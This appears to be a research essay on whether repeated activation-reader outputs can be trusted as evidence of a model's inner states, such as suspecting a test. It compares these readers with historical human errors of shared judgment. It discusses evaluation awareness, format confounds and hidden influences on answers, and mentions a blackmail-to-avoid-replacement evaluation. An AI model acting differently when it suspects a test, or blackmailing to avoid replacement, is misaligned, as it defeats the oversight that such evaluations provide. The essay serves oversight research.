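| The reader's own knowledge | Resampling, or rewording the question | Asking without an activation, or with an unrelated one |
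| Text inversion | Resampling, or reading adjacent tokens | Reading the same text when the model's state differs |
| Answer habits | Resampling | Asking about many activations, or asking the opposite question |

Resampling would expose none of the errors in the table. Adding coders wouldn't either, because coders judge only what a reading means.

Detecting errors that come from the training text requires a second set of descriptions by a different author. In Zhang and Turner's experiment, Claude wrote both the true and the false summaries, so the two NLAs could still share any of Claude's habits that persisted under both sets of instructions. Summaries written by people or by an unrelated model would make a stronger test. If NLAs that started from such different summaries made the same claim, it would be hard to attribute that claim to either set.

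Asking an oracle the same question without an activation shows how it answers from its own knowledge. If it answers "yes" nine times in ten both with and without the activation, the activation has added nothing. This check can find claims that the oracle adds, but not those it leaves out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation represents and what an oracle can put into words. If an oracle could not put a concept into words, its readings would consistently omit it, which would look like agreement that the concept was absent. A probe trained to find that concept could reveal the omission.

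Text inversion is the hardest of the four to test for, because researchers must change the model's state without changing the text near the activation. They can fine-tune the model, add a vector to its activations or change something much earlier in the prompt. Jakkli and colleagues recommend that evaluations of oracles routinely include tests of this kind, along with a check in which the oracle receives no activations. Bauer and colleagues still list text inversion among the main obstacles to evaluating their improved oracles. Passing these tests shows that a reader responds to the model's state, but the reader may still describe that state wrongly.

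Asking the opposite question can expose a tendency to answer "yes". Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with one that must be false if the first is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, and an observer can detect it without knowing the right answer. An auditor could likewise ask an oracle whether the target model takes a prompt for a test and whether it takes the prompt for real use. If the oracle answers "yes" all ten times to each question, the agreement is no evidence for either answer.

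This check finds only contradictions, so it misses a reader that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say "yes", contradictions revealed 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that both models in a pair accepted in their written answers. For probes, the range was 5 to 77 percent. Only known answers could distinguish the remaining shared errors from agreement on the truth.

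## Human observers who agreed and were wrong

Observers sometimes agree on a wrong answer before the right one is known. Biologists miscounted human chromosomes for decades, fingerprint experts attributed a print from a terrorist attack to an innocent man, and psychologists trusted signs in drawings that had no diagnostic value. In each case, later evidence lets us trace how the observers came to agree.

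### The human chromosome count

Most human cells have 46 chromosomes, the thread-like structures that carry the genes. From the early 1920s until 1956, biologists thought the number was 48. According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, at least 40 studies confirmed that figure over 33 years.

At the end of the nineteenth century, estimates of the number of human chromosomes ran from 16 to 38, and most observers favoured 24. In 1912 de Winiwarter counted 48 in cells from ovaries and 47 in cells from testes, where he had missed the small Y chromosome. Theophilus Painter found the Y in 1921 and settled on 48 for both sexes. In 1923 he noted that his best cells showed only 46, but he kept the count at 48.

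Tao-Chiuh Hsu published one of the confirming studies in 1952, and *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* gives his counts. He counted 48 chromosomes in all four of the skin cells he examined and in 91 of 124 spleen cells. He counted 46 in only 11 spleen cells, and other numbers between 44 and 49 in the remaining 22. In the spleen cells, the wrong count of 48 outnumbered the correct count of 46 by more than eight to one, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong number. Counting another hundred cells in the same way would probably have given much the same result.

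The chromosomes in these preparations were poorly separated, so an observer often had to decide whether a dark shape was one chromosome or two. That explains why the counts varied, but not why so many of them came to exactly 48. The most likely reason is that observers knew the accepted number and counted doubtful shapes in whichever way gave that number. The counts alone can't prove this, but nineteenth-century observers, who had no accepted number, disagreed widely. Their methods were also cruder, which could also explain the disagreement.

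Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected the human chromosome number in 1956 at the University of Lund in Sweden. *The reversal of human phylogeny* lists the three techniques they combined. They grew cells in culture, which gave them single dividing cells instead of slices of tissue. They added colchicine, which stops cells in the middle of division, when the chromosomes are compact. They then put the cells in a dilute solution, which swelled them and spread the chromosomes apart. Their method set the standard for later work, according to *Resurrection of Hereditas, a journal with almost 100 years of tradition*, so other laboratories could check the new number on equally clear material.

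Hsu had come close to the same result. He already worked with cultured cells, and he discovered the swelling effect by accident during the studies in which he counted 48. He had also earned his doctorate at the University of Texas when Painter was its president, so he almost certainly knew the accepted figure. The 40 confirming studies had different authors and used different cells, but they shared the number 48 and most relied on preparations too unclear to contradict it, so as evidence they were worth far fewer than 40 independent counts.

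### A fingerprint from Madrid

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a plastic bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify them. Three examiners working for the FBI attributed one print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and a court-appointed expert agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in jail. The print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), traced how four experienced people made the same mistake.

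The misidentification of Mayfield began with a computer search of databases that held the prints of more than 47 million people. The search produced lists of similar prints, and Mayfield's was fourth on a list of twenty. Daoud's prints were not in the databases, so every candidate was wrong, but a search this large can find very close resemblances. If two unrelated fingers looked this similar only once in 100 million comparisons, a search through 470 million fingers would still find about five that did. Any examiner who then looked at one of them would face the same misleading evidence.

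The first examiner found as many as ten points where ridges ended or split in similar positions on both prints. He then began to see details in the blurred print from the bag that were clear only in Mayfield's, which brought his total to fifteen. When investigators later compared the blurred print with Daoud's, only ten of the fifteen points corresponded to real features of Daoud's finger. The other five had come from Mayfield's print, so they could not be evidence that the two prints matched.

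The upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's fingerprint at all. Under the FBI's rules, a single difference excludes a match unless the examiner has a valid explanation for it. The examiner decided this part came from a separate touch, perhaps by another finger or another person. But the ridges continued smoothly across the gap between the two parts, and the pressure was the same on both sides, which suggested a single touch.

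A second examiner then verified the match, knowing that a colleague had already made it. The head of the unit also agreed, without fully examining the prints himself. He later told investigators that his high regard for the two examiners had biased his review. Two more examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. One decided that the comparison was too difficult for the time he had. The other returned the prints and may have mentioned his concerns in passing. Neither examiner's doubts led to a new examination, so the official result was unanimous.

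The head of this unit had not had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since 2001, although the unit had completed thousands of identifications. This near-perfect agreement could mean either that first examiners were so careful that there was nothing to dispute, or that verifiers were reluctant to object.

The court's expert seemed to offer a more independent check. He had spent his career in the San Francisco police laboratory, and Mayfield's own lawyers chose him, though from three names the FBI laboratory had recommended. He found sixteen matching points and testified on 19 May that the print was Mayfield's. The Office of the Inspector General gave his agreement as a reason for not blaming the FBI's verification procedure, since he had no colleagues to please. His agreement is good evidence that the mistake didn't require pressure from colleagues. But he also knew the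 FBI's answer, because the court had appointed him to review it, so his agreement is much weaker evidence that knowing the earlier answer did no harm.

Spanish examiners had compared Mayfield's prints with the one from the bag and reported a negative result on 13 April. Two days later, before learning their reasons, the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. At a meeting in Madrid the following week, a Spanish examiner pointed out eight similarities but also several differences, including some in the upper left part of the print. Three Spanish teams then examined the print again and found the differences irreconcilable. In mid-May the Spanish police matched the print, including the upper left part, to Daoud's right middle finger. They told the FBI on 19 May, the day the court's expert testified.

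Even after seeing Daoud's prints, the FBI's examiners disagreed at first. Some still thought the print was Mayfield's, some thought it was Daoud's, and others suggested that it combined the two men's prints. On 24 May, the laboratory withdrew the identification of Mayfield and declared the print unusable. It did not name Daoud as the source until July.

All four people who identified Mayfield worked from digital images of the same print, and the last three knew that someone had already made the match. The FBI examiners also had great confidence in their laboratory. By April they had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. The Office of the Inspector General found that they did not know this when they made the identification, but that learning it probably contributed to their failure to reconsider.

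The Spanish teams were an exception. Their laboratory had heard the FBI's full argument before they examined the print again, and they still rejected the match, so knowing an earlier answer doesn't force an examiner to agree. The Spanish examiners belonged to a different organisation and had already committed themselves to a different answer. They also gave no weight to the tiny details, such as pore shapes, that the FBI's examiners had used to support the match.

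### Signs in drawings and inkblots

In the Draw-a-Person test, a clinician asks someone to draw a man, a woman and themselves, and looks for signs of personality or mental illness in the drawings. In 1967 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which signs went with which traits. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) reports that 91 percent of the clinicians associated unusual eyes with suspiciousness, and 82 percent associated a large or emphasized head with intelligence. Manuals for the test listed similar signs. Many earlier studies had failed to show that the signs were valid.

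The Chapmans then tried to reproduce the clinicians' beliefs in students. They gave each student a set of drawings, each with two statements about the person said to have drawn it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The statements described symptoms, drawn from six that the clinicians had linked to features of drawings. The Chapmans assigned the statements to the drawings at random, so no feature went with any symptom. After looking through the whole set, the students said which features went with which symptoms.

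The students reported the same connections as the clinicians, such as unusual eyes with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with manliness. The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation, in which people see a relationship between two things that are unrelated, related more weakly than they think, or related in the opposite way. Because the assignment was random, the students could not have learned the connections from the drawings and must have brought them to the task.

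The Chapmans repeated the experiment in 1969 with the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. They asked clinicians about signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder, and a large majority named responses such as feminine clothing or genitals. Students who saw inkblot responses paired with personality statements named the same signs, although the researchers had arranged the pairs so that the correlation was zero.

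An invented example shows how such a belief can survive years of practice. Suppose a clinician sees 100 drawings, 40 of them with unusual eyes, and half the patients are suspicious whatever they draw. Twenty patients will be suspicious and draw unusual eyes, and the clinician may remember them as confirmation. Another twenty will draw unusual eyes without being suspicious, thirty will be suspicious but draw ordinary eyes, and the other thirty will not be suspicious and will draw ordinary eyes. Suspicion is equally common among patients who draw unusual eyes and those who draw ordinary ones, but the clinician will notice this only by comparing all four combinations. Watts and colleagues report that people give too much weight to the cases in which both things occur.

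Training doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. In a 1976 experiment by Dowling and Graham, students studied descriptions of behaviour paired with the scales of a personality questionnaire so that no description went with one scale more than another. Undergraduates who knew little more than the names of the scales reported a connection for six of the ten descriptions. Graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported one for nine. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, paired handwriting samples at random with invented personality profiles. People who knew nothing about handwriting analysis also saw connections that weren't there.

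The students in the Chapmans' experiments had not heard the clinicians' answers, read the manuals or treated patients. They shared only the ordinary associations of their culture, in which wide or strange eyes suggest suspicion and a big head suggests intelligence. These associations were enough to make people who had never met agree on false signs. Activation readers learn from human writing, so they could pick up such associations too.

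### A test of second opinions

After the Mayfield case, an FBI review committee recommended that researchers test how accurate fingerprint examiners are. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 examiners using 744 pairs of prints. Each pair had one print like those found at crime scenes and one clear print from a known person. The researchers knew that 520 pairs came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. They found the non-matching pairs by searching a database of more than 58 million people for close resemblances, so these pairs were similar to the kind that had misled the FBI.

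Each examiner judged about 100 pairs of prints without seeing anyone else's answers, and about 23 examiners judged each pair. The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, or about 0.15 percent. Five examiners made these errors, and no two made the same one.

No other examiner who saw the six pairs identified them as a match, so blind second examinations would have caught all six errors. On one pair, one of 30 examiners declared a match, 24 correctly ruled it out, and five reached no firm conclusion. A second examiner chosen at random from the other 29 would have had an 83 percent chance of contradicting the first. On another pair, 22 of the other 25 examiners ruled out a match. Most examiners found a third pair inconclusive, so a second examiner would probably not have contradicted the first, but would not have confirmed the match either.

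Examiners could still sometimes make the same false identification. Four of the five crime-scene prints behind the six errors came from galvanized metal, where the processing had often turned the ridges light instead of dark. Only 18 percent of the crime-scene prints in non-matching pairs came from this surface, so the errors had a common cause, even though they fell on different pairs. Finding no shared false identification in 224 pairs is also compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to 1.3 percent of such pairs misleading two or more examiners in a group of this size. A resemblance as rare as the one between Mayfield's print and Daoud's could easily be missing from the test.

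Examiners made the opposite mistake much more often, and these errors did coincide. They ruled out a match in 7.5 percent of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85 percent of examiners did so at least once. In one pair the known person's print was badly distorted. Of the 18 examiners who received it, 15 wrongly ruled out a match and none identified it correctly. If one of those 15 had asked another of the 18 for a second opinion, the chance of getting the same wrong answer would have been 82 percent.

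Across all the matching pairs, an examiner had a 5.3 percent chance of wrongly ruling out a match. This is lower than 7.5 percent because it includes prints that examiners considered too poor to compare. If examiners' errors were independent, two examiners would both rule out the same match about 0.3 percent of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimate the real figure at 0.85 percent. A second examiner would therefore repeat about 16 percent of false exclusions and catch or at least question the rest. Blind checking works well here too, but not as well as it would if errors were independent.

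Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 of the examiners 25 of their earlier pairs again after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89 percent of their identifications and 90 percent of their exclusions. They repeated none of the four false identifications included in the retest, but they repeated 30 percent of their false exclusions, nearly twice the 16 percent rate at which a different examiner repeated such errors. The two rates come from different selections of pairs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a second examiner catches more of these errors than the same examiner does on a second attempt.

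*Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a later study of palm prints with a similar balance of errors, in which 226 examiners made two false identifications and 552 false exclusions. Examiners in both studies evidently tried harder to avoid false identifications than false exclusions. This may partly explain why examiners rarely make the same false identification, since one who hesitates over a misleading pair can call it inconclusive.

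### How such failures become known

People know about the chromosome count and the Mayfield case because something later exposed the observers' error. Such cases show that agreement can fail and how, but not how often. To calculate a failure rate, a researcher would have to collect every case in which observers agreed, including those in which they were right, and find out the truth about each one. Nobody has done this for chromosome studies or for the thousands of matches that FBI examiners verified without a dispute.

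Famous mistakes attract more attention than ordinary successes, so a selection of cases like this one can make agreement look less reliable than it is. It can also have the opposite effect, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody has discovered. The Mayfield error could have gone undiscovered too. Spanish police had Daoud's fingerprints only because of an immigration matter, and without them nobody could have shown whose print was on the bag.

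The Chapmans set the true correlation to zero, so they did not have to rely on a mistake coming to light. But they chose signs that clinicians already believed in, so their results do not show what proportion of clinical signs are illusory. Of the studies here, only the fingerprint tests measure how often agreement fails, and their rates apply to the prints the researchers selected and to examiners who knew they were being tested.

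### Copied errors and errors that people make separately

The table compares the groups on three features that could explain why their errors coincided.

| Observers | Knew an earlier answer | Had similar training | Used the same technique or material | Made the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromosome researchers | Yes | Probably | Largely | Yes |
| FBI examiners who confirmed the match | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
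| Court's expert | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Clinicians | From manuals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Chapmans' students | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Examiners in the 2011 test, false identifications | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examiners in the 2011 test, false exclusions | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

The examiners in the 2011 test belonged to the same profession as those in the Mayfield case and used the same general method, but no two of them made the same false identification. Common training therefore doesn't distinguish the cases where observers agreed on a wrong answer from the one where they didn't. The clearest difference is that the examiners in the test didn't know each other's answers. Another is that Mayfield's print resembled Daoud's unusually closely, so some examiners might have made the same mistake without knowing anyone else's answer.

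Casework by firearms examiners, who decide whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun, provides strong, direct evidence that knowing an earlier answer increases agreement. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a study of real casework in Europe in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. If informed examiners disagreed in 2 percent of cases, for example, uninformed ones would disagree in about 9 percent. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had a higher professional status. The correct answers in casework are unknown, however, so the study does not show how many of the extra disagreements exposed a mistake.

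Keeping observers apart would not have helped with the Chapmans' students, who had no earlier answer to copy. Examiners in the fingerprint test also made the same false exclusions without any contact, because a distorted print misled each of them. Blind checking can stop an error from spreading between observers, but it can't correct a false belief they already share or a misleading image they all receive.

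People discovered errors of this second kind by changing the technique or the material. Tjio and Levan spread the chromosomes out, and the Chapmans removed any real connection between the drawings and the symptoms. Correcting the Mayfield error also took new material. The FBI stood by its match when the Spanish examiners disagreed, and withdrew it only after receiving another man's fingerprints to compare.

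## Whether agreement on checkable claims carries over to uncheckable ones

Later evidence settled the chromosome count and the source of the Madrid fingerprint. Nothing comparable can settle the claim that a model suspects it is being tested, because no independent record of a model's suspicions exists. Researchers have measured how often repeated claims are true only when they could check the claims against the input text or a secret word they had planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their results on false claims, including the finding that recurring claims are more often true, apply to claims about the input text, not the model's cognition.

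Some researchers have proposed judging a reader's uncheckable claims by its errors on checkable ones. Denamganaï quotes Blank and colleagues, who built a benchmark for readers and put "low confidence" in a reader's unverifiable claims if its verifiable ones are largely false. Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, would take the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for uncheckable ones. Both rules are sensible precautions, but the lower bound could be wrong. Readings get themes right more often than names, and "the model suspects a test" is more like a theme, so a reader that gets most names wrong might still be right about that claim.

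### Changing what the model has reason to suspect

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, so they changed conditions that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the readings changed. They took readings at 50 random tokens of Claude's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and their grader flagged the transcript if at least one reading mentioned a test.

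They first compared sixteen evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with real use. The grader flagged two of fifty Claude Code transcripts, and they took this 4 percent as a rough noise level. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on ten of the sixteen evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude's own output never mentioned a test. Claude voiced suspicion of a test in more than 5 percent of transcripts on only one evaluation, in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

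The gap between 4 and 5 percent is too small to mean much, because two transcripts out of fifty are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5 to 14 percent. An evaluation just above the line may therefore be no different from ordinary coding. Chance is much less likely to explain the far wider gap that Anthropic reports between SWE-bench Verified and real conversations.

The any-one rule requires almost no agreement. If mentions occurred independently, a rate of one mention per thousand readings would flag 5 percent of transcripts. The rule still missed cases on the blackmail evaluation, where it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude stated its suspicion. Even readings taken right next to a written statement of suspicion didn't mention it. An auditor who required several matching readings would have missed more cases.

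Next, the researchers steered Claude by adding a vector to its activations as it ran. To get the vector, they subtracted Claude's activations on a matched control prompt from its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested. They added a small multiple of this difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share. This held even for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam questions on which Claude never voiced suspicion. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment that subtracted the vector at increasing strengths on nine alignment evaluations. Six had almost no signs of suspicion to remove. On the other three, mentions of a test fell steadily in both the readings and Claude's own output as the strength increased.

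Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a message beginning "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab". The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Unlike resampling, these comparisons test validity, because the researchers changed how likely the claim was to be true and checked whether the readings changed with it. A reader that described every activation as a test would fail all three comparisons.

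### Suspicion or an artificial look

Šekrst and Geld object that a state encoding only a prompt's artificial look would change in the same way. Their objection is strongest against two of the three comparisons, the realism edits and the comparison with real use, because both change the text. Rewriting the chemistry question removed its list of lettered options as well as a reason for suspicion, so a reader that merely reconstructed nearby text would also have mentioned exams less often.

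Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so it is a better test. But the vector comes from a prompt about being tested, and adding it puts that topic into the activations that the NLA receives. The topic could therefore appear in the readings without Claude having come to believe anything. Claude's own statements of suspicion also fell when the researchers subtracted the vector, so the vector affects Claude as well as the NLA's readings. This doesn't show whether the vector changes a belief or only how readily the topic comes up.

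Experiments with probes show that format can easily be mistaken for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B the usual way, to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. She then tested it on user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and on the opening lines of dialogues from a test of conversational reasoning. She also trained a second probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the correct label. The table gives the share of each group that the probes classified as evaluation.

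| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the format. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that the second probe succeeded because it recovered a genuine signal of context. That conclusion is less secure, because the second probe was trained and tested on the same four sources. It could have succeeded by recognising the dialogue collection and the rewriting model's style, without detecting anything about evaluation.

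Another precaution is to match the training prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trains its probe on 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests evaluation or deployment. This removes most differences in format. But some of the evaluation prompts mention a benchmark or test, so the probe may respond to the subject of testing rather than to a suspicion of being tested.

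This evidence doesn't show that the readings of Opus 4.6 were wrong in the same way, and the 94.5 percent figure doesn't show that the usual probe was wrong about Llama. Llama may actually have represented a multiple-choice question as a test even though the request originally came from a user, so a prompt's origin doesn't reliably indicate how the model represented it.

### A change of vocabulary that no text would reveal

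Readings could also describe an internal state wrongly because the NLA uses words in its own way, like the hypothetical one that swaps "mouse" and "rabbit". The proof by Denamganaï that reconstruction can't detect this is short. Let σ be any rule that rewrites each possible text as a different one, with no two texts ending up the same. Suppose the verbalizer, AV, applies σ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor, AR, undoes σ before it starts. Then

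(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where ∘ means that the step on the right comes first. The activation that comes out is the same as before, so every score based on comparing it with the original is the same too. A second proposition states that how well a person can judge claims from the readings depends on whether the person and the NLA give the words the same meanings. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that people will understand the readings correctly.

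Checking for agreement can't detect a rule that consistently swaps meanings either, but it would detect some other rules. Coders usually match readings by meaning, so a rule that turned similar sentences into unrelated ones would lower agreement.

If an NLA swapped two claims about the text, using each where the other was true, someone could discover the swap by checking the text. Suppose instead that it swapped only "the model suspects a test" and "the model recognises a familiar kind of task", which both concern the model's processing. The reconstruction score, the agreement rate and the accuracy of every checkable claim would stay the same, but every reading about suspicion would be wrong.

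The proof shows only that this is possible. Training starts from ordinary English and penalizes large departures from it, which makes arbitrary exchanges unlikely. Denamganaï also had a reconstructor from a different NLA interpret readings from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, and it did no worse than the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did 12 percentage points better on one version of the test. But the test used descriptions of conversations, so it could not detect unusual meanings for words about the model's processing. For those words, a slight shift between two closely related descriptions is more plausible than a private code.

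### True accounts among close rivals

Denamganaï used line-ups to measure what people could learn from readings. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of a conversation, such as what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight altered versions by changing one or two claims. Another language model tried to pick the true account using an NLA reading of the conversation.

A judge can sometimes guess the answer from the accounts alone, for example because all the rivals share a phrase. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with a reading from a different conversation and used the result as a floor. The gain is the share of the distance from this floor to a perfect score that the right reading covers:

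gain = (AUC − floor) / (1 − floor)

AUC is the share of rivals that the judge ranks below the true account, with ties counted as half. With readings from the Qwen model, the judge's AUC was 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain equal to 12 percent of the distance from the floor to a perfect score of 1. The gain was 26 percent with Gemma's readings and almost 100 percent when the judge received the conversation itself.

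The readings were much more useful for identifying the conversation, and the judge scored 0.857 with Qwen's readings when the rivals were true accounts of other conversations. So a reading often contains enough to identify its conversation, but not enough to settle which of two similar claims about that conversation is true. Suspecting a test and recognising an exam format are two such claims.

Other readers did no better. The gain was 19 percent with an activation oracle's answers for Gemma and at most 7 percent with the logit lens. The oracle received only the request "Describe this text", which is not how people normally use one. Each NLA reading was also a single greedy sample. Repeated sampling, which the experiment didn't test, might have brought out details that the greedy sample left out.

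These line-ups are an easy case, because every claim can be checked against the conversation. Denamganaï proves that for such claims a reading can't contain more information than the conversation does. A reader can therefore add information only about things the conversation doesn't determine, and claims about those things are also the hardest to check.

### A hint that no reading mentioned

Denamganaï also tested whether a hint caused a model's answer, a fact about processing that the text doesn't settle. The two models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. On one question, Qwen chose B without a hint, but switched to D when the prompt included a professor's opinion that the answer was D. When the professor favoured B, it chose B, as it would have done anyway. In both transcripts with a hint, Qwen gives the suggested letter, so only the run without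 a hint shows which answer the hint caused.

The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, so a judge who knew the right answers could do well without learning anything about the model. Denamganaï therefore also scored the judges on questions where every hint was wrong. Whichever questions he used, no method of judging from the readings had a gain above 8 percent.

The activations nevertheless contained the information, since a linear probe separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. But none of Qwen's 465 readings or Gemma's 630 mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. An auditor counting the readings would have found complete agreement that no hint was involved.

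The result is better evidence about omissions than about false claims. The hint was in the prompt, so the readings also left out a checkable fact. They might have mentioned it at another token, since Denamganaï read only the position where the probe had worked best for Qwen. Even so, the experiment shows that hundreds of readings can omit something that the activation encodes and that affects the answer.

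Bazzani and Mossing ran a related test on Qwen3-8B. They showed the model 30 questions with a black square marking the correct option, then a final question with the square on a wrong option. They compared cases in which the square had misled the model with cases in which the model gave the same wrong answer without the square. A judge had to identify the kind of case from a reading taken at the last square, given 48 other readings labelled with the correct verdict.

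The judge's performance improved over the first 100 steps of NLA training and then levelled off, and later changes to the training method didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Denamganaï found such information with probes, though in other models and with other hints, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. The labelled examples also make success harder to interpret, because the judge could learn from them which words tend to accompany misled answers, even if no reading correctly stated that the square had influenced the model.

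### Facts about a writer that the model could not report

Readings do better on some facts that the text never states. Bazzani and Mossing collected blog posts, old books and English essays, and removed any that gave away the writer's age group, the period of the book or the essayist's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B for these attributes in 32 different wordings, giving it either the document or NLA readings from a few points in the document. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the readings than with the document for almost every wording.

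This is good evidence that readings can contain true information that the target model doesn't report when asked. The readings did more than repeat the text, since the documents didn't state the answers. But the answers are facts about a writer, and a capable model can infer them from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the documents, was much more accurate than Qwen. The experiment therefore gives more reason to trust readings about what a model has inferred from its input than readings about what it believes or intends.

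### Training a reader to avoid false claims

If accuracy carries over from checkable claims to uncheckable ones, training a reader on checkable claims should improve both. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs this way for a final 50 steps after the usual 500. During these steps, Claude Opus 4.8 scored each reading's accuracy from 1 to 9. It checked claims about the text against the passage, and claims about what came next against four continuations sampled from the model. This score accounted for about half of the variation in the reward, and reconstruction accounted for the rest.

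The short phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate. Vagueness, which Claude also rated, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The readings lost much more detail when the penalty applied throughout training. For example, one baseline reading of an announcement about a Korean language programme wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The version trained with the penalty throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university.

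Under the scoring instructions, claims about the model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing", so a false claim about suspicion brings no direct penalty. Accuracy might still carry over, because the same weights produce both checkable and uncheckable claims. A verbalizer that learned to write only what the activation supports would improve on both. But it could also learn a narrower rule, such as leaving out uncertain names, and continue to invent motives. Or it might mention inner states less often, since the instructions also describe the worst readings as "mostly invented, wrong, or uncheckable".

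One of Bazzani and Mossing's results suggests that accuracy training could even make uncheckable claims worse. They added a vector for a concept to the model's activations while it processed an unrelated document, then tested whether NLAs could detect the concept. After the accuracy training, the NLAs mentioned it less often, probably because the judge compared claims with the passage and the sampled continuations, so the training favoured content that the text supports. The other tests, including the one with secret words, showed no meaningful decline. Nobody has yet measured whether claims about suspicion or intention became more accurate.

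### How far success with planted secrets extends

The best argument that agreement is also informative about uncheckable claims comes from the secret-word experiments. Torrielli and colleagues found that readings were more likely to be correct when they agreed, even though the word never appeared in the text. Agreement can therefore be evidence about something that only the activation reveals. The same weights and sampling procedure produce claims about secret words and claims about suspicion, so it would be strange if agreement were informative about one but not the other.

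But "the model suspects a test" contains two claims, that the activation has something to do with tests and that the model's attitude to this is suspicion. Naming a secret word is a good stand-in for the first claim because it only requires identifying a topic. An oracle's answer of "moon" counts as correct whether the model is hiding the word, hinting at it or merely associating it with the prompt. The experiments have not tested how often repeated readings are right about the attitude.

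The verbalizer's training also gives a specific reason to expect shared errors about attitudes. Claude wrote the warm-start summaries under instructions to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt is deliberately leading and introduces unknown biases, which they tried to limit by using mostly ordinary text rather than conversations with an assistant. If Claude tends to attribute suspicion to any model given an exam question, the verbalizer may have learned to do the same.

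Even if agreement were equally strong evidence for uncheckable claims, many repeated claims would remain in doubt, because the claims that auditors care about may rarely be true. For secret-word answers, passing Bauer and colleagues' agreement filter multiplied the odds of being right by about 19. If the same factor applied to claims that a model suspects something, and 5 percent of those claims were true, passing the filter would raise the probability that such a claim was true to 50 percent. If the factor were only 2, the probability would be less than 10 percent. Researchers have not measured this factor for any claim about what a model suspects.

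### An experiment that would decide it

A direct measurement requires a model for which it is known, prompt by prompt, whether it believes it is being evaluated. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) come closest in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluation or the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol serves as a label for whether the model took a prompt for a test.

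The researchers tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it, using ten linear probes, 22 scores from a method similar to the logit lens, and an activation oracle. They asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and compared the scores it gave the two answers. They built all these tools on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. No method consistently did better than chance.

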